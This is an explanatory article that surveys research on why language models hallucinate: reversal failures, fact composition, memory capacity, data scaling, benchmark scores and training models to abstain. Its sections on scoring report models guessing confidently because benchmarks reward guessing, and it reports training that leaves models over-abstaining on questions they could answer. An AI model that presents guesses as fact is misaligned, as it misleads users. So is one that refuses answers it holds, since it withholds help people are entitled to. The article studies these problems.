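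Real text often states a fact in both directions, which can hide a model's failure to infer one from the other. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son. The comparison understates the gap because the reverse test left out pairs that GPT-4 had already got wrong. The cause is less certain than in the fine-tuning tests because the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, but people probably do write about celebrities' parents mostly in one order.

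If a source states a fact in both orders ("A is B" and "B is A"), however rarely, enough text will eventually supply the missing order, so the error is not structural. If the source only ever uses one order, the error is structural for a model trained in the usual way. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) notes that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare.

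#### Rearranging the data

Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping chosen parts such as names intact. The backwards copies added no new facts, but these models did much better on reversal tasks than models trained the standard way with the same amount of computing.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented marriages. They stated each marriage in only one direction, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", and added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which contain no new information. Accuracy on reversed questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%.

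The method is sensitive to wording and to the length of the names. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model sometimes learned to repeat the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the names were numbers that fit in a single token, but it was only 10% when the names were three tokens long.

#### Changing the objective or the network

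A model can also learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a sentence, which makes it predict earlier words from later ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two fill-in-the-blank methods on invented celebrities. BERT, which learns by filling in blanks and can read in both directions, scored 86.4%. A Gemma model, which reads only from left to right, scored 45.0% after training on copies of sentences with some words blanked out, each followed by the full sentence.

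When the researchers never blanked out the name that the reverse question asked for during training, accuracy fell to zero. The models apparently need practice at predicting that name. This may also be why the sentence "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" works, because it makes the model predict "Alice" after a mention of a wife. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the two were stored separately. So the new objectives corrected the answers, but it isn't clear that they gave the models a single, reversible version of each fact.

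Masked diffusion models start with hidden tokens and can fill them in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one-layer versions trained on pairs of letters in only one order scored between 34% and 56% in the other order, while a comparable left-to-right model scored zero. Filling blanks explains only part of this result, because practice with "[blank] is B" is not the same as practice with "B is [blank]". The one-layer model also stores the link from B to A independently of the tokens' positions, so training in one order strengthens a link that the model can use in the other.

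To test this, they changed only how the network represents positions. Reverse accuracy on short sequences fell from 43% to 12% with a method that ties a token's contribution to its position in the text, and rose to over 99% with one that keeps position almost entirely separate. In LLaDA, a large diffusion model, training on forward facts also raised the probability of correct reverse answers, though they remained less likely than correct forward answers.

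Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that transformers represent the same concept inconsistently in different roles. They report that a design that predicts internal representations, rather than only words, overcomes the reversal curse without reversed data or blanks.

#### Reasoning before answering

Current models still show a milder form of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but fail to answer which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The models did worse on such reverse questions than on direct ones, but did no worse when they could choose from a list of answers. So the models had often stored the link but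 had trouble retrieving it.

Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reverse questions. For instance, a model might list bands from Manchester and recall where each one started, which turns a reverse question into several forward ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) finds that related facts in the reasoning help a model reach the answer, and that the extra tokens help regardless of their content because they give the model more computation. But if the model invents some of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be a hallucination too.

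### Combining two facts

Some questions require a model to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. If a prompt states that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771, a model should be able to give the birthday of Frédéric's father. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer cannot reliably combine facts in this way when the prompt lists enough of them.

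Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people and then the professions of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. To see why this is hard, imagine that Grace has the list of mothers and Faye has the list of professions. Each can send one message to Xavier, who must answer the question, but Grace and Faye cannot talk to each other. Faye does not know whose profession Xavier needs, so she has to send the whole list. If there are n possible professions and every list is equally likely, her message takes n log₂ n bits.

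In a single layer, the token for "John" is in Xavier's position. It can look back at the whole prompt, but only once, before it has found out who John's mother is. If the layer has H attention heads, each producing d numbers with p bits of precision, then at most H(d + 1)p bits about the professions reach that token. When this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes fail, with a probability of at least

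(n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) / (3n log₂ n)

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a limit of 66,048 bits. A list of 5,000 professions needs about 61,000 bits, so the theorem doesn't imply any errors. A list of 10,000 needs about 133,000 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least 17% of the time. The minimum error rate implied by the theorem never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

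The theorem holds for every setting of the layer's parameters, so more training data cannot help, however it is arranged. But real transformers have many layers, and Peng and colleagues say that the proof does not work for more than one. A second layer can look up Helen's profession after the first has found that John's mother is Helen. A model can also do this by reasoning step by step, writing "John's mother is Helen" before looking for her profession.

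For tasks with longer chains, such as finding an ancestor many generations back, the number of reasoning steps a single layer needs provably grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)). The constant in the proof is so small that, with the sizes above, the bound exceeds one step only when n reaches hundreds of millions.

Replacing attention does not necessarily remove the one-layer limit. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for state-space models, which include Mamba. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a form of attention designed to overcome the one-layer limit.

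A model may also have to combine facts from its training data rather than from the prompt, and the order and form of the data may matter more in that case. Ma and colleagues credit the idea of their "identity" sentences to Lin and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that such sentences let a model combine two facts even when it was trained only on single facts.

Peng and colleagues make a separate argument about transformers with any fixed number of layers. Such a transformer can produce its next token using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Some problems probably need more memory, such as determining whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one state to another. If so, a transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on some large enough cases, whatever its training data. The argument depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture about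 memory, and it does not establish how large the cases must be. It also does not cover models that write out their reasoning, which gives them a place to store intermediate results.

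## What have experiments with more data and larger models found?

If a learner retained all its training data, its errors on arbitrary facts would fall as the missing mass fell. But a language model has a fixed number of parameters and can get a fact wrong even when that fact was in its training data. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know exactly which facts the training data contained, which is hard to establish for a crawl of the web.

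### Training on a known set of facts

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training small transformers from scratch only on entries from Google's Knowledge Graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. Each fact appeared only once in a dataset. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million facts, and the next had ten times as many. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The researchers prompted each model with a subject and a relation, and counted the answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list it for that pair.

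Larger models hallucinated less on facts from the training data, and so did models that made more passes over the data. A model needed at least 20 passes to get close to its lowest hallucination rate, whereas developers usually train on a text once or a few times. However, the larger dataset led to more hallucinations when model size and the number of passes were fixed.

Even on the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen in training. Reaching that rate required a model about ten times larger than the usual guideline recommends for that amount of data, and so about ten times the computing. Always choosing the most likely token reduced the rate to about 1.5%. But many questions have several right answers, such as the names of a paper's authors, and the model gave fewer of them this way.

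Every model hallucinated at least half of the time on facts held out of training. Repeating the training data helped with the facts it contained, but many extra passes eventually made models hallucinate more on held-out facts.

These results don't mean that adding web pages makes a chatbot less accurate. Hron and colleagues suspect that results would differ for ordinary text because it repeats facts many times and contains patterns that a model can learn without memorising.

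They also trained detectors to spot the hallucinations, and found that the errors of larger, longer-trained models were harder to detect. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of a detector's warnings are right as it catches more of the errors. This measure depends on how common hallucinations are, although they say it does not. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half of the answers are hallucinations, about 95% of its warnings are right. If only 5% are, about 49% of its warnings are right, even though the detector is no worse at distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers. Part of the reported effect may therefore come from larger models making fewer errors. The detector would still be less useful to someone who has to check its warnings.

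### How many facts fit in a model?

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier experiments that tried to measure how much a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues estimated 3.6 bits per parameter using random sequences. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising the database Wikidata would take about one trillion parameters, although they trained for too few passes to reach full capacity.

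A birthday contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the birthdays of 8 billion people would take about 34 billion parameters, even if the model stored nothing else. Many current models are larger than that, but they must also store grammar, code and other knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, partly because structured knowledge competes with them for space.

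Basareh and colleagues report a much more optimistic result. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise every fact in a random dataset, carefully tuning the training settings and allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. The required width (the number of values that represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so they conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width.

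But each entity has its own row in the model's embedding table, so the table grew with the dataset and total memory grew much faster than width. Memory had to grow because random facts cannot be compressed. The experiment is better evidence that short training and poorly tuned settings can make a model's capacity look smaller than it is.

### Why adding facts can raise errors

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, give a formula for what happens when facts outgrow memory. Suppose there are N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers that follow no pattern. A model sees the answers to M of them, stores what it has learned in B bits, and has to answer every question. Its average error rate is then at least

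(M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term is the familiar cost of guessing about facts the model never saw. In the first term, δ(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on the facts it did see, given B/M bits of memory for each. There are Kᴹ possible lists of M answers, but B bits can distinguish only 2ᴮ of them. If Kᴹ is larger, some lists have to share the same memory state, and the model will answer identically whichever list is correct. A standard result from information theory gives δ(B/M) as the smallest D for which

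log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) ≤ B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). No error is necessary when the model has at least log₂ K bits per fact, which is 3.32 bits for ten possible answers. Wang and colleagues calculate the minimum error rates for 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and a memory of 160 bits.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum error on all 5,000 questions |
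|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 27.5% | 88.8% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the model sees more facts, it gets a larger share of the seen ones wrong, but its overall error rate falls slightly. The error rate that rose in Hron and colleagues' experiment was the one on seen facts, so their finding is compatible with more data being useful. In the last row, the model has seen every answer and is still wrong 83.1% of the time, so more text can't lower that figure. For a model of fixed size that has to answer, these errors are structural in the sense used here, and only more memory or an outside source would remove them.

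Under the formula, extra data does not have to hurt, because a model could keep the old facts intact and not learn the new ones. To see what happens in practice, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on made-up names, each paired with a random digit. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter, whose size depends on a setting called the rank.

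| Facts taught | Error on taught facts, rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%, so the smaller adapters retained almost nothing of the largest set. The theory predicts this pattern, but lack of storage probably didn't cause it. The 28,672 digits contain only about 95,000 bits, while even the rank-4 adapter has roughly 3 million parameters. The model made ten passes over two sentences per fact, so it saw each fact only 20 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this is far too few. The experiment shows that a fixed training recipe can fail to teach facts as more are added, well before the model runs out of space.

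Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a similar limit for a model that classifies claims as true or false. They assume that the model was trained on every true claim, that truth follows no pattern, and that true claims are very rare. If the model accepts every true claim and has b bits of information per fact, it must also accept at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. With 7 bits per fact, it would accept nearly three false birthdays per person on average, and with 12 bits about one for every 11 people. A stricter threshold would reject some true claims as well. In their theory, learning general rules uses part of the same memory, so text that improves a model's reasoning may leave less room for arbitrary facts.

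If memory is the bottleneck, removing training data might help. Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cram Less to Fit More* by using the training loss to choose which data to keep. A model trained on the reduced set matched the factual performance of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ten times its size, trained on the full dataset. They also found that when the data contains more facts than a model can store, ordinary training leaves the model storing fewer than it could, especially when some facts are much more common than others.

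### Rare facts

Real text is full of such differences in frequency. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on questions closely tracked the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues also found that year that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities.

*Predictable Confabulations* examined how frequency and model size work together. Its researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with known sizes, the scores roughly followed

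quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In this formula, ten times as many parameters improve the score as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

This does not prove that size matters more than data, because more works on a topic also mean more facts to learn, and developers often train larger models on more text. The formula explains only 60% of the variation, and models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. But the errors look like those of a model that lacks the capacity to store rare facts. Eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B listed were the same book with different years. Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a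 median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with only 32 works in the catalogue. The formula above implies that raising the school dropout score to 0.90 would take about 33 trillion parameters, but the researchers estimate about 50 trillion.

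If a model stores only the L most common facts, the share of questions it cannot answer is proportional to 1/L^(a−1), where a is the power-law exponent, by the same calculation as for the missing mass. The same researchers measured an exponent of 1.23 for the frequencies of scholarly concepts. If facts follow the same curve, halving that share requires about 20 times as much memory, however much text the developer has.

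### More text for the same model

The most direct test of more data is to train the same model on more text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reports scores after 125 to 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The figures below show the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answers on two sets of factual questions.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.3% | 10.0% |
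| 250 billion | 38.0% | 14.6% |
| 375 billion | 44.1% | 16.2% |
| 500 billion | 46.8% | 17.2% |

More text clearly helped. On TriviaQA, each doubling of the training text removed about 14% of the remaining errors. If this continued, reducing the error rate from 53% to 5% would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as much text. This extrapolation is very rough because it relies on one short run, and exact matching also counts some correct answers with unusual wording as errors. The scores are not enough to tell whether the error rate would eventually level off.

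In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) compare models over a much wider range of training data. They identified every person, place and other entity mentioned in English Wikipedia, then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. Wikipedia contained 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of the number used to train OLMo-2-1B, an open model with the same design and a similar size.

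On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, their models answered 7.4% correctly overall, compared with 13.9% for OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on roughly a thousand times more text. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the text, the scores were 66% and 74%. The additional text therefore brought a modest gain, mostly on rare facts, and OLMo-2-1B, a small model, still got most of those wrong. The comparison is not fully controlled, because OLMo-2-1B was trained on many other kinds of text besides Wikipedia, while the questions are about facts in Wikipedia.

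More training does not improve every ability steadily. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus saved at different points in training. In one test, they showed the models obviously true and obviously false statements with the correct labels, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The models' ability to choose what is true over what merely sounds true rose and fell repeatedly during training, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

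Scores on some of their other tests swung widely during training. In one, the answers to the example sums counted up (1, 2, 3), and the model had to solve the next sum rather than continue the count. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods and superficial shortcuts compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models were more stable on easy tasks but showed the same swings on harder ones. These tests used unusual prompts designed to elicit shortcuts, so the swings don't show that a model's everyday hallucination rate was equally unstable.

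### Scores of current models

The most capable models are much better at recalling facts than any of those above. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model can answer correctly, partly correctly or wrongly, or it can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports three scores:

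- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right.
- The net score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. It runs from −100 to 100.

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate by this definition is 10/40, or 25%. Dividing by all questions would give 10%, and dividing by attempted questions would give 14%.

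When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored slightly above zero. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the accompanying paper, gives the first two results below. The next two come from a September report by Artificial Analysis (2026), and the last two from a snapshot of version 1.1 from about early November 2026. Some figures are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

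| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 both answered 22% of questions incorrectly, but Haiku's hallucination rate is much lower because it answered far fewer questions correctly and usually declined to answer. A very low rate can even be a sign that a model has little factual knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier snapshot by Artificial Analysis.

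Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also attempted more of the questions it could not answer correctly, so its net score stayed the same. These differences mostly reflect when a model answers rather than abstains, which developers can change without adding pretraining text.

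Accuracy is closer to a measure of stored knowledge, and the best accuracy rose from 39% to about 67% in less than a year. More data alone can't be credited for the rise, because other things changed too. Artificial Analysis sees a strong relationship between size and accuracy on this test among models whose sizes are public. It also tested the two Fable models with a safety system that sends some questions to a different Claude model, so their scores partly reflect other models' answers. Version 1.1 of the test then dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed.

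Post-training can also add errors. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make a model memorise false statements it generated during that training.

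## Can a model be trained to say that it does not know?

The error floor for base models does not apply to a model that declines to answer when it lacks a fact. Post-training can teach models to decline, but many still guess often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models, and think better scoring would make hallucinations rarer. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply that no reward can teach a transformer to recognise when it does not know something.

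### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday averages 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes, because if some answer must be right, at least one has a probability above zero.

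"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to requests from real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user, so an honest abstention may score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

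On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, so o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2% when both were instructed to make their best guess because only correct answers counted. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from caution rather than less knowledge.

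Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by scores on tests that treat an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A method that turns wrong answers into abstentions doesn't raise these scores, and it lowers them if it also turns a few correct guesses into abstentions. This explains why models could keep guessing after post-training, but not how much of their guessing comes from the scoring.

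In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test. In an early phase of their work, they trained three open models by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for errors. They then scored all the models with a rule that penalised errors and gave zero to a model that always abstained. On TriviaQA, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, averaged about −0.13 after training without the penalty and +0.03 after training with it. Training with the penalty raised all three models' scores on both question sets. *KARL* (2026), another study of abstention training, found that a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward never abstained on reasoning tasks.

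### A stated confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. OpenAI's preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which contradicts its own formula and would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. The later version in *Nature* gives 3.

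Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The American SAT once did it, and several Indian entrance exams have too. The new part is stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that usually guesses scores better when the penalty is low, a model that usually abstains scores better when it is high, and neither can adjust. A model that is told the penalty can guess when it is low and abstain when it is high.

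To see how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models of the time. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The table shows shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a percentage point.

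| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. (With no penalty, the check chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

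Stating the rule was not enough by itself. The models usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a chatbot still has to estimate how serious an error would be.

### Can a transformer detect its own ignorance?

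Ackermann and Emanuilov think the scoring argument fails to identify the cause. They argue that a transformer must always continue the text, so it can only do what OpenAI calls guessing. But a model can continue the text without guessing by declining to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on 63% of SimpleQA questions.

The choice between answering and abstaining can also be seen inside the network. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely first token of an answer with its score for the most likely first token of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The model went on to do whichever had the higher score 97.6% of the time.

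They traced this choice to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Even amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold did little to stop the models from answering unanswerable questions. The networks therefore contain a mechanism for withholding an answer, but developers can't fix it by strengthening one part alone.

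Ackermann and Emanuilov's second premise, that a transformer cannot detect its own ignorance, is harder to dismiss. They argue that a token's probability reflects patterns in text and not knowledge. A low probability might mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the fact is rare or the wording unusual.

Evidence from whole answers suggests that a model has some information to guide abstention. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues studied a method in 2022 that asks the model whether its own proposed answer is true. Terven and colleagues used this method with Qwen3-14B and compared the model's scores for the tokens "True" and "False". A randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time on TriviaQA and 65% of the time on NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, compared with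 the 50% expected by chance.

They then trained a separate copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions. Its input was only the question and the proposed answer, with no documents or reference answers. The figures rose to 85% on new TriviaQA questions and 79% on NQ-Open, although it was not trained on any NQ-Open questions.

Nguyen and colleagues instead compared answerable questions with ones that had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Recognising such a question differs from recognising that one never learned a particular birthday. Their models' initial preference for answering was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, so they often failed to use the signal they had. A small network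 that read the activity of the components behind the choice made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

Ackermann and Emanuilov call it a category error to say that a transformer "knows" or is "uncertain". They may be right, but whether or not they are, useful abstention depends on how well a signal predicts errors, and none of the signals above does so perfectly. If a rare fact that the model has learned looks much like one it hasn't, as their argument suggests, a cautious model will also withhold some correct answers.

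Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, distinguish questions that a model could have answered correctly from those where it lacks the knowledge. Abstention is suitable when the model lacks the knowledge, but otherwise it gives up an answer that a better search might have found. They tested a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, using its judgement of its own answers to choose among several attempts. This worked well in most settings, but no signal for choosing an answer was best in all of them.

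The third premise is that abstention is only another text pattern, which appears when a prompt resembles cues from training. Post-training does teach a model when to write certain words, but those words are useful if they appear on the right questions. If training only made a model refuse more often at random, the share of wrong answers among those it still gave would stay the same. In Terven and colleagues' main experiment, that share fell from 43% to 22%, so the model mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. It might still rely on superficial cues, such as an unfamiliar kind of name, which could fail on new topics.

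Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that models prompted or fine-tuned to abstain still give false answers, and conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucinations. They give no figures for how often such models err. Existing abstention training does leave errors, but their argument does not show how many must remain.

### What abstention training removes and what it costs

According to OpenAI's preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and then increase them, possibly because training a model to give answers it does not know also teaches it to answer when it lacks the facts. R-Tuning, a method from the same period, instead based its training examples on what the model already seemed to know and taught it to express uncertainty about the rest. More recent work often uses reinforcement learning,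 which can directly reward a model for declining to answer.

Terven and colleagues used 504 TriviaQA questions for reinforcement learning in their main experiment. A right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer scored −t, and an abstention scored 0. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t, so it creates the same incentives. Terven's team trained with thresholds (t) of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested on new questions with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

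The table compares the original model, given only a prompt stating the threshold, with the model trained using the best-scoring of four versions of the training. The last row for each set of questions uses the separately trained judge, which decides whether to show the original model's answer. The shares are averages over both test thresholds, calculated from the published results.

| Questions | Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
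|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Prompt only | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| TriviaQA | Reinforcement learning | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | Separate judge | 26% | 4% | 69% |
| NQ-Open | Prompt only | 15% | 42% | 43% |
| NQ-Open | Reinforcement learning | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| NQ-Open | Separate judge | 5% | 4% | 91% |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning removed about four-fifths of the errors but also about half of the correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for an error. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses none, the score per 100 questions falls from 45 to 22. If an error loses one point, the score rises from 11 to 16, and if an error loses three, it rises from −57 to just above zero.

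Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions that the trained model answered by only about 2 percentage points. With the separate judge, the share fell from about 41% to 21%. Training made the model more cautious in general, which is less useful than the adjustable caution that Kalai and colleagues want.

The training method may be partly responsible. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several replies to the same question. If every reply attempts an answer, each one's reward includes the same deduction of t, which cancels out in the comparison. The model therefore gets a direct signal about this deduction only when at least one reply abstains. Terven and colleagues did not establish that this caused their results, which varied considerably between training runs.

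Performance on NQ-Open was much worse. The error rate fell sharply, but nearly half of the answers the models still gave were wrong. At the tested thresholds, every method scored below a program that always abstains. Learning to abstain on one set of questions therefore carried over only partly to NQ-Open, even though both sets contain short factual questions in English.

These figures overstate the errors because the grading program required an exact match with a listed answer. A person who reviewed 150 replies with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of the 62 the program had marked wrong were right. The sample was not representative, so it does not give a corrected error rate. With the corrections applied, the judge kept its advantage on TriviaQA, but the results did not show that it beat always abstaining on NQ-Open.

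*KARL* found a better trade-off when it trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions. Compared with prompting alone, its method reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 and 20.3% for Qwen2.5, and raised accuracy by 4.0% and 3.3%. The method aims to avoid an "abstention trap", in which a model that gets many questions wrong early in training learns to abstain too often. A simpler reward with separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions caused a large early drop in accuracy.

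*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls how much accuracy a model trades for fewer hallucinations. Developers can therefore choose how cautious a model is, but a better signal of when it is wrong would let them remove more errors for each correct answer lost.

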